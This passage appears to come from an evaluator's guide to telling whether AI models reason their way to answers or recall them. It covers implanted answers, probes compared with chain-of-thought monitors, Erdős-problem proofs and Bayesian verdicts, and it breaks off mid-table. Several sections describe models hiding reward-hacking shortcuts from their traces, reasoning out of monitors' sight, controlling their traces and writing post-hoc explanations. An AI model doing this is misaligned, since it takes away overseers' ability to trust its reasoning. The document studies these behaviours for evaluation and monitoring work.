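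In one example, a distilled model had correctly answered that the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy, takes place in the matrix of the mitochondrion. After the researchers implanted "intermembrane space" as the answer, the model wrote a long trace defending it. The model went through the stages of respiration, considered and rejected the matrix, and wrote that it would double-check before confirming the implanted answer. Weighing alternatives is normally a sign that a model is working something out, but here the model rejected the correct one for a false reason.

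The term "post-hoc explanation" implies that the answer came first, which can't be confirmed from the PER. Fine-tuning might have changed what the model recalls about mitochondria as it writes, so that the false trace did lead to the answer. An evaluator looking for retrieval can treat both cases alike, because the answer came from the training text either way.

### What made models follow the cue or the memory

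Both interventions changed some answers for every model and subject area. When the cue and the implanted answer agreed, they were more effective together than alone. When they disagreed, some answers followed the cue and others followed the implanted answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and compete to determine the answer.

R-PSR and T-PSR were both lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. R-PSR, T-PSR and PER were all lower for larger models, and lower for the reinforcement learning group than for the distilled models.

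The two groups of models also differ in their base models and training data, so the training method may not explain the difference between them. To compare methods more directly, Wang and colleagues gave one distilled model, R1-Llama-8B, several kinds of further training on MMLU's mathematics and logic questions. They then used a cue and an implanted answer that pointed to different wrong options.

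| Further training | Followed the cue | Gave the implanted answer | Neither | Normal accuracy, mathematics and logic | Normal accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers without traces | 39.2% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 47.9% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with forgetting | 19.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

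The last row shows a method that Wang and colleagues developed to correct a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, if the model makes eight attempts at a question, each correct answer earns a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, and each attempt is reinforced according to how far its reward exceeds the average. If the model reasons its way to two correct answers and gets the rest wrong, the average is −0.5, so each correct attempt is 1.5 above it. If the model also retrieves the answer in four other attempts, the average rises to +0.5, and each correct attempt is 0.5 above it. Each reasoned attempt then gets a third of the credit it had before, and each retrieved attempt gets the same credit as a reasoned one. The method therefore adds a step that makes the model less likely to produce the memorised answer directly.

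Wang and colleagues interpret low rates as a sign that reasoning dominates, but low rates can have other causes. If the trace has no effect on a model's answer, a cue inside the trace won't either, and R-PSR will be low. A high R-PSR may mean only that the model defers to experts. T-PSR is ambiguous too. Fine-tuning on correct answers without traces teaches a model to recall answers, yet it lowered the share of implanted answers from 38.1% to 31.1%. The fine-tuning may have strengthened the memory of the correct answer, which then competed with the implanted one.

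Inserting a false step into the trace would be a better test of whether the answer depends on it than an expert's opinion. In the original street-lamp item, which mentions only an evening-flowering herb, the evaluator could insert "this herb's only pollinators are day-flying butterflies". A model that relies on its trace should then answer "stay the same". If it answers "fall" without comment, the inserted step probably didn't affect the answer. A good model may instead notice the error and correct it, so the evaluator has to read the rest of the trace.

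Wang and colleagues also studied R1-Llama-8B's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. They selected the 5% of heads whose activity best predicted which answer the model would give. Copying these heads' activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random heads. Copying in the other direction produced the implanted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for random heads. These heads clearly affect the answer, but they might simply carry the implanted answer, in which case the result doesn't show that they control whether the model reasons or retrieves.

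The implanted memories also differ from most natural ones because the fine-tuning repeated each question and its wrong answer eight times, which is closer to training on a leaked test item than to reading about a finding in a newspaper. The experiments therefore show that an answer learned through repetition can override or shape the reasoning, but they can't measure how often models retrieve benchmark answers. Frontier models also have far more than 32 billion weights. They would be harder to mislead if the trend with size continued, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this for very large models.

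### When the answer appears

An evaluator can also look for when a model settles on its answer. Wang and colleagues stopped traces after each step and checked which answer the model favoured. The model initially favoured the implanted answer. This preference gradually weakened in the examples where reasoning determined the final answer, but persisted throughout in those where retrieval did.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied timing without implanting anything, and in much larger models. They used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of 198 GPQA questions. At successive points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

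1. A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activity up to that point. Simple probes that read a single token performed near chance, so the researchers used one that learns which parts of the text so far to give the most weight.
2. They cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately.
3. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model had committed to, or replied that it couldn't tell.

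If the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer without revealing it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They measure it by how much faster or slower the monitor's accuracy rises than the accuracy of the other method:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy| over the trace

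| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe, which reads the model's internal activity, predicted the answer accurately almost from the start, while the monitor, which reads the text, matched its accuracy only as the trace went on. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its internal activity and from its text at about the same rate, which suggests that the model needed to write the steps. The result for GPT-OSS is less clear, because the gap between the probe and the monitor on GPQA-Diamond was still about half as large as on MMLU.

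The gap compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe were ahead of the monitor by the same margin throughout. A value near zero therefore doesn't mean the text revealed everything. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answers did remain somewhat ahead.

Boppana and colleagues also found this contrast between the benchmarks when they stopped traces once the probe was confident. This cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of what the models wrote about MMLU questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer.

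The difference depends on the model as well as the question. In distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, answers to MMLU questions became predictable later than in the full model. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. So one model may need written steps to answer a question that another answers at once.

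Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark the places where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These occurred almost only in traces where the probe showed a large shift between answers, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty. But the shifts didn't consistently happen at the marked places. A "wait" in the text is some evidence that the model's answer was still unsettled during that trace, but not that the answer changed at that word. The Krebs cycle example shows that there are exceptions, at least in a small model with an implanted answer.

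### Why an early answer may still be synthesis

Boppana and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger on MMLU because its questions mainly require recall. But a model can also combine facts without writing anything, because each token passes through many layers and later layers can use the results of earlier ones. A model that has never encountered the street-lamp study could connect white lamps, moths and pollination while reading the question. A probe would then find "fall" before the first word of the trace, even though the model had synthesized the answer.

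Recent models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this ability, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best result among models tested earlier. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), links better reasoning without a trace to lower perplexity in the base model and to some changes in architecture. The ability is therefore likely to grow as developers build base models that predict text more accurately.

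An early answer shows that the model didn't need the written steps, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it. To find out, the evaluator can force early answers to both the original question and a variant. In the role-swapped street-lamp item, butterflies pollinate the herb and moth caterpillars eat its seeds, so the correct answer is "rise".

| Answer to the variant before any trace | Answer to the variant after the trace | Likely explanation |
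|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The model combined the facts while reading |
| Fall | Rise | The model started from recall or a shortcut, and the trace corrected it |
| Fall | Fall | Recall or a shortcut determined the answer, and the trace didn't change it |
| No clear preference | Rise | The model needed the trace to work out the answer |

The evaluator should use the probabilities the model assigns to the options, or many repeated attempts, because a single forced answer could be a guess. The model could also produce the result in the first row by recalling "fall" for the original question and computing only the answer to the variant.

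Questions about findings from after the training cutoff provide a second comparison. Suppose a model answers correctly, before writing any trace, on 70% of questions about older findings and 65% of equally difficult questions about new ones. Then it probably recalled few of its early answers. If the second figure were 35%, only slightly above chance for three options, the model would probably have retrieved most of its early answers to the older questions.

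### How training can change what a trace mentions

Developers can accidentally make traces less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a high reward without doing the task as intended.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈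 4.1).

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. It also concerned shortcuts in training tasks, so evaluators can't use its percentages to estimate how many benchmark traces conceal retrieval.

If a developer rewards reasoning traces that look like derivations, or penalises phrases such as "I remember this result", a model may learn to stop mentioning that it remembers a result while still recalling it. Evaluators should ask the developer whether any part of training graded the traces. If it did, or if the developer won't answer, a trace that doesn't mention remembering the source is very weak evidence against retrieval. A trace that does mention it is more informative, though a model can also describe an answer as well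 known when it isn't.

### Whether the traces of frontier models are informative

Reasoning traces contain information that answers lack. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. Detecting retrieval is a different task, but traces can help there too, because a model may write that it recognises a problem or remembers a paper and then leave this out of its final answer.

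A trace is also more trustworthy if the model can't easily control what it writes there. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Lee, He and colleagues gave models problems together with rules about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 2.7% of the time in its trace and 61.9% of the time in its final output. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded from the study that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time.

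Later results are less reassuring. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its trace. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet. The model supplied many of the solutions and traces in the studies of unsound reasoning and reaction mechanisms, so its traces deserve particular caution.

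A model with low control over its reasoning trace is unlikely to be carefully editing the trace to hide something, but it can still write a post-hoc explanation, which requires no such editing. The model with the implanted Krebs cycle answer had no instruction to conceal anything. It had learned from another model's traces what reasoning looks like, and it wrote a similar trace for the answer it already had.

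The benchmark results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that traces are most informative on questions that are hard for the model, but the set of hard questions changes quickly. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the AI Security Institute and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, needed written steps to answer GPQA-Diamond questions, but an evaluator can't assume that a model released in late 2026 needs them too. To settle this, the evaluator can test whether the new model can answer the same questions without a trace.

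### What each level of access allows

The checks differ in how much of the model an evaluator needs to see or change.

| Access | Additional checks |
|---|---|
| Answers only, or answers with a summary of the trace | Turn reasoning off where the provider allows it, and compare answers to originals and variants |
| Full trace, read-only | Look for signs of recall, find where the model commits to an answer, and check whether the final answer follows |
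| Full trace that the evaluator can edit | Insert a false step or a cue, or cut the trace short and force an answer |
| Model weights | Train probes, copy internal activity between runs, or implant an answer by fine-tuning |

A provider that shows the full trace may not let users edit it and have the model continue from the edited version. Tests that use cues, false steps or forced early answers therefore often require a model with downloadable weights. An evaluator could run these tests on an open model to learn which questions in a benchmark tend to need written steps, but the results wouldn't establish how a different model answered those questions.

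Some providers show only a summary of the trace, usually written by another model. The summary can omit the sentence in which the first model recalled the answer. It can also connect two steps that were unconnected in the original trace, which removes a gap that might have indicated retrieval. A program also can't use the summary to find the point in the trace where the answer stopped changing, because the summary may put the conclusion first or omit earlier candidate answers.

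A summary can still help to rule out guessing, and it can reveal retrieval if it contains details that only the source would supply. The absence of such details is even weaker evidence against retrieval than it is in a full trace, because summarizing may have removed them.

When the evaluator can see only a summary of the reasoning, the most useful remaining test is to compare answers with reasoning turned on and off. If the model is equally accurate on a set of questions without reasoning, it didn't need the hidden trace for most of them, and the evaluator can check for recall using variants of the questions and questions from after the training cutoff. If accuracy falls sharply, the trace helped produce some of the correct answers. It may have helped with retrieval, because writing down related facts can help a model recall an answer.

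The evaluator could also ask the model for a full derivation in its visible answer, then score the derivation with the mechanism rubric. But the model may write the derivation after it has reached the answer in its hidden trace, so even a perfect derivation would show only that the model can explain the answer.

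## Proofs of problems listed as open: derived or recalled

Since late 2025, mathematicians have had to decide in public whether AI systems derived their proofs or recalled them. Most cases concern problems from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand. AI systems have solved many that a widely used website listed as open, and volunteers have then searched the literature for earlier solutions. They sometimes found one, so people have reversed some of their verdicts.

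### What "open" meant on the problem list

The mathematician Thomas Bloom began the list in early 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, so he collected a couple of hundred for his own use and put them on a website. By early 2026, the site had 1,179 problems, 483 of them counted as solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

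*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains that calling an Erdős problem "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Such a search can easily miss a solution in a paper that never mentions Erdős, or a general theorem that covers the problem as a special case.

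In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, began browsing the site, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. That month OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI described the searches in the November report by Bubeck and colleagues. GPT-5 was useful because it could match a problem to a result that used different vocabulary. A model that can do this might also recall a published solution when asked to solve the problem, and nobody would recognise the source from the wording.

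The same report includes an experiment in which GPT-5 very probably did derive something. It concerned gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper studied how long the steps can be if each must reduce the function by no more than the step before. Its first version proved that any length up to 1/L works, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. A later version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result, and it proved a limit of 1.5/L.

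Bubeck says the paper was too recent to be in the training data, and he checked the reasoning trace for web searches. The answer is also evidence against recall, because a model recalling the later version would probably have given 1.75/L. The proof differed from the later version's and was closer to the one in the prompt, so the model had extended the argument it was given.

### Problem 397 and problem 728

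Let C(m) be the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of such numbers, with no number in common, are equal. The answer is no, because for every k from 3 upwards

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, the first two factors are 20 and 70 on the left, and 6 and 924 on the right. C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), which makes the two sides equal.

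Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, found this family in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's Aristotle system, found the same one soon afterwards. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues cite an online discussion in which one person called that question too easy.

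Both systems may well have trained on that discussion or another like it, and a shared source would explain why they gave the same family. But the proof only multiplies a few ratios of the form C(x)/C(x − 1), so two capable solvers could also have found it independently. The published record doesn't show which happened.

Nobody found an earlier solution to problem 728, which asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. Sothanaphan (2026) gives the history in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, but the problem's wording was vague and the proof covered only one reading. Members of the site's forum agreed on the reading Erdős had probably intended. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.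 KoishiChan, a forum member who had found earlier solutions to several other problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched for one to this problem and found none.

The argument was less new than the result. It reduces the problem to finding m and k such that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides C(m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In binary, for instance, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11, which produces two carries, and C(3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof then counts the values of m in a range for which some small prime produces too few carries, or one of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high prime power. These values don't fill the range, so at least one of the remaining values must work.

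Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way in a 2015 paper, treating the digits of a number as if they were random. His paper kept k fixed, while the new proof lets it grow with the logarithm of n and uses a more complicated divisor. When forum members asked him about the proof, Pomerance replied that a modification of his argument should give a similar result. He then wrote it up, with slightly stronger bounds. The AI proof therefore counts as synthesis as far as anyone knows, but it was a small enough step from the published work that Pomerance could take it within days.

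### Google DeepMind's attempt at 700 problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers. Human mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, which was often trivial.
- 13 were correct for the intended problem.

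The researchers sorted the 13 into four categories. Two are full solutions with no known predecessor, and two more solve part of a problem. In five cases, Aletheia pointed to a solution that was already published. The other four are "independent rediscoveries", in which Aletheia gave its own solution and people later found an earlier one.

| Rediscovered problem | Earlier source | Evidence about recall |
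|---|---|---|
| 397 | The 2012 Chinese selection test | Years older than the model |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the solution | Aletheia didn't open the post during the run, but may have trained on it |
| 935 | A comment from November 2025 on another problem's page | Aletheia didn't open the page, and the comment is later than the base model's training cutoff |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | The trace never opens the paper but repeatedly mentions its 1983 sequel |

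Feng and colleagues read the logs to make sure that Aletheia hadn't copied these solutions during the run, but no one can tell from logs what a model learned in training. They call the danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces published knowledge without crediting it. They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. The two researchers who made the 1981 remark apparently didn't know that it answered a question of Erdős, so searching for his name wouldn't have led to it.

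Problem 935 belongs to the same category, but here the evidence is against recall. Aletheia can't have taken its construction from a comment that it neither trained on nor opened. It could have learned the ingredients elsewhere, since Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise. "Rediscovery" therefore describes a solution's place in the history of mathematics, not how the model produced it.

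A solution without a known predecessor can also involve very little synthesis. Aletheia solved problem 652 by reducing it immediately to a published theorem about how often points lie on curves. It cited a paper in which the researchers couldn't find the theorem, and it got the exponents wrong, although the logic still held after the correction. The researchers judged that none of the four apparently new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

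### How a literature find moves an entry

Feng and colleagues spent more effort on checking the literature than on any other step. They had once counted nine of Aletheia's solutions as new, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier work or flaws in the questions. The last change came after they had released the study, when the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 935 matched his own comment on problem 367. On 5 February 2026 they reclassified that solution as a rediscovery. The total remained 13, but the split changed from five new and eight in the literature to four new and nine in the literature.

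Aletheia appeared to have solved eight of the 13 problems itself, but people have since found earlier solutions to four of those eight. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians also solved the other four years ago and considered the solutions too minor to publish. An evaluator should therefore hesitate to call a solution new when the problem is obscure.

The mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It distinguishes AI solutions that stand alone, those alongside a solution in the literature, and those that build on the literature. An entry leaves the standalone group if someone finds a solution in the literature, which no search can rule out. As of their February revision, Feng and colleagues counted eight full and two partial solutions across all AI systems as novel.

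One of the eight, for problem 281, has an earlier solution in the literature, but the AI system's proof is different. This is some evidence that the system didn't recall the published proof, though it may still have known the result. People on social media briefly celebrated problem 333 as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI, until Feng and colleagues pointed out that the answer follows immediately from a theorem Erdős had published with Donald Newman before he posed the question.

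### Two tests designed to limit recall

Two projects choose problems whose solutions a model is unlikely to have seen. First Proof uses problems whose contributors have unpublished proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős uses conjectures that were still open.

| | First Proof, second round | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, with short unpublished proofs | 68, with no known proof in August 2026 |
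| Attempts | The organisers ran four AI systems | Five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours |
| Checking | Two or three expert referees per proof | A computer checks a proof in Lean |
| Result | At least one passing grade on 7 problems | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 (3%), and the others solved none |

In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, developers ran their own systems on ten lemmas. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced about five correct solutions and Aletheia six. In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, which makes it harder for developers to report only successes or to help the model. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, assessing correctness, novelty and the accuracy of citations.

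First Proof can show that a model proved a result without having read the contributor's proof. The contributor can also compare the two arguments, much as a grader compares a reasoning trace with a source mechanism. But even if the contributor's proof is unpublished, the result may already be in the literature, because contributors could have missed an old remark, as everyone did with problem 1089. The proofs are also short, so a strong model might need only a standard technique.

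An overlooked solution is much less likely for the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, because Bloom chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades. The models had no internet access, but they could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A correct proof therefore shows that the model went beyond anything known to be in the literature, though not how far. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, that a formal check alone doesn't show that a proof makes a new mathematical contribution. First Proof's referees do judge novelty, but their verdicts are partly subjective.

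Repeated attempts provide another kind of evidence. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, counting the official run and later ones, and on first inspection the disproofs used three distinct arguments. It also proved conjecture 126 in all four attempts, again with three distinct arguments, which gave bounds of different strengths. A model reciting a stored proof would be more likely to give the same one each time. Repeating one argument isn't good evidence of recall, though, because a problem may have only one natural solution.

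The 3% dates from the benchmark's first run and is a poor guide to how many of these problems are still out of reach. GPT-6 Astra solved five when given larger budgets and more attempts. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Every model tested by then had a stated cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on some of those proofs, so evaluators will have to leave out the affected problems when testing them.

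### Proofs with no earlier proof to recall

AI has since proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limited how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Liu, he released the proof as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note.

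No model can have recalled a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, so retrieval of complete answers can't explain all of AI's success in mathematics. It is still unclear how much of the argument in such results was already known, which determines where a proof falls on Tao's spectrum of contamination with prior literature.

Conjecture 1 in FrontierMath Erdős shows how one might begin to tell whether a proof was derived or recalled. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best published construction had brought that fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.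 The literature contained constructions of the same general kind, but none that achieved this.

Comparing conclusions is much easier than comparing methods. GPT-6 Astra's proof builds a sequence of matrices with special properties, and Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) while trying to understand it. Conjecture 571, about how many edges a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, has many partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that it will take some time to work out how the AI proof relates to those results.

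A model's answer may also draw on unpublished work. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work, according to Liu. The absence of a published proof does not rule this out. First Proof may have the same weakness, because its problems are new to a model only if the contributors' proofs have not reached the model's developer by some route other than publication.

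### The plagiarism argument

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that under current reporting practices, no one can tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone else's work. Developers keep their training data private, and even with access, a result could be hard to find because it may appear in another formulation or language. Researchers often don't publish their full exchanges with the model, so readers can't tell how much the humans contributed. Failed attempts also go unreported, and developers update models so often that others may be unable to repeat an experiment. Mossel concludes that claims of reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement, which requires that evidence could refute it.

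Mossel also describes how plagiarism can happen unintentionally. A model reproduces a published argument, and the user asks whether the result is known and gets the reply that a search found nothing. The user then announces a discovery. Mossel considers this common because a model's output comes with no record of the training documents it depends on. Mossel proposes that every discovery attributed to AI be published with the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model, and the complete log of prompts and responses.

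The record on the Erdős problems supports much of this. Problem 1089 is probably a case of the unwitting reuse that Mossel describes. For problem 728, some people thought a human had supplied a mathematical observation, and resolving that question depended on Barreto's clarification and on Tao vouching for the result.

But the same record shows that people can refute a claim of novelty without seeing the training data. They did so for problems 397, 333 and 1089 by finding an earlier text. The secrecy of that data does prevent them from confirming novelty, because a failed search of public literature leaves private data unexamined. This matters more for obscure problems than for famous ones. It is easy to imagine that a solution to an obscure question went unnoticed, but hard to imagine that a training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unknown to any mathematician.

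Retrieval is also distinct from plagiarism, and a missing citation is weak evidence of where an argument came from. Aletheia's answer to problem 333 repeated the argument of Erdős and Newman and cited their paper in its last line, so it was retrieval with attribution. Its solution to problem 935 didn't credit van Doorn, but the model had never seen van Doorn's comment, so it can't have copied it. A missing citation needs correcting whether the argument was retrieved or derived.

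Mossel's case is stronger for parts of a proof than for whole proofs. A model can prove something new with a lemma or trick taken from an uncredited paper, and a computer check will accept it. FrontierMath Erdős meets some of Mossel's demands. It fixes the problems in advance, counts every failure in the official run and links to transcripts where these have been published, but it can't supply the developers' training data. For problem 1089, a searchable copy of Aletheia's training data would show whether the 1981 paper was there. The suspicion of plagiarism would be unfounded if the data contained neither the paper nor any text repeating its remark. Finding the paper would show only that Aletheia could have recalled the result, and someone would still have to test whether it did.

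## Reaching a verdict on an answer

Different tests of the same answer may support different verdicts. For example, a model may match the source mechanism perfectly, but its training data may include a text that explains that mechanism. An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to combine such evidence and see how much each test adds.

### Bayes' rule for one correct answer

The evaluator begins with a probability for each route the model might have taken, and multiplies it by how probable the new evidence would be if the model had taken that route. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1 again:

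P(route | evidence) = P(route) × P(evidence | route) / Σ P(r) × P(evidence | r)

The sum runs over all the routes r.

The probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose the street-lamp item has a fourth option, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Suppose also that the ecology is hard enough that a model that tries to work out the answer succeeds 40% of the time, while a model that recalls the finding is right 95% of the time. Before looking at the answer, the evaluator gives guessing a probability of 0.2, and retrieval and synthesis 0.4 each. The table shows what happens to 10,000 such attempts as the evaluator considers each piece of evidence.

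| Evidence | Its probability under guess, retrieval, synthesis | Guess | Retrieval | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2,000 (20%) | 4,000 (40%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| The answer is correct | 0.25, 0.95, 0.4 | 500 (8%) | 3,800 (64%) | 1,600 (27%) |
| The trace matches the mechanism | 0.05, 0.6, 0.7 | 25 (1%) | 2,280 (67%) | 1,120 (33%) |
| The model solves a variant with a different answer | 0.25, 0.15, 0.6 | 6 (1%) | 342 (34%) | 672 (66%) |

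(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The correct answer raises the probability of retrieval from 40% to 64%, because on a hard item a model that recalls the finding is much more likely to be right than one that has to work it out. On an easy item, where both methods succeed 95% of the time, retrieval and synthesis would remain equally likely, at 47% each.

The mechanism match nearly excludes guessing but barely changes the probabilities of retrieval and synthesis, because a model that had read the explanation would match it almost as often as one that had worked it out. The variant separates these two better, because a model that works out its answers is four times as likely to solve it as one that retrieves them (0.6 compared with 0.15). Solving it doubles the probability of synthesis to 66%. After three tests, there is still a one in three chance that the model retrieved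 the answer.

The "guess" column is based on random choice. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut, such as assuming that human interference harms plants, should add a separate column for that shortcut.

The verdict also depends on the starting probabilities. If retrieval starts at 70% and synthesis at 10%, the same three results raise synthesis to 22%, but swapping those starting values raises it to 93%. The evaluator should base the starting values on dates and the exposure audit, and show the result for a range of values. If the finding appeared after the model's training ended, retrieval should start close to zero.

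### When the summaries left the mechanism out

Suppose the audit shows that the model could have read only summaries that gave the result without the mechanism. A model that recalls "fall" from the newspaper article would have no explanation to recite, so the probability of a mechanism match under retrieval might be 0.1 instead of 0.6. Repeating the second step with this figure gives probabilities of 2% for guessing, 25% for retrieval and 73% for synthesis. If the model also solved the variant, the probability of synthesis would rise to 91%.

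The trace and its rubric score are the same as before, but the probability of synthesis after the match is 73% instead of 33%. The difference comes entirely from the content of the summaries, so the audit must record which links of the mechanism each text includes.

The figure of 0.1 is reasonable only if a model seldom builds the right mechanism around a recalled result. A strong model might do so more often. If the figure is 0.4, the probability of synthesis falls back to 42%, so the evaluator also needs to test whether the trace produced the answer.

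### Measuring the probabilities

An evaluator can replace the illustrative numbers by running the same tests on items the model has definitely seen and on items it can't have seen. If 30 of 50 seen items produce a full mechanism match, the estimate for seen items is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of item. Technical reports confirm that two small mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, were trained on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Another set, GSM1K, came out after both models' training cutoffs. The researchers made the models answer without a reasoning trace, then changed the wording of the questions, or both the wording and the numbers.

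| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased | New wording and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
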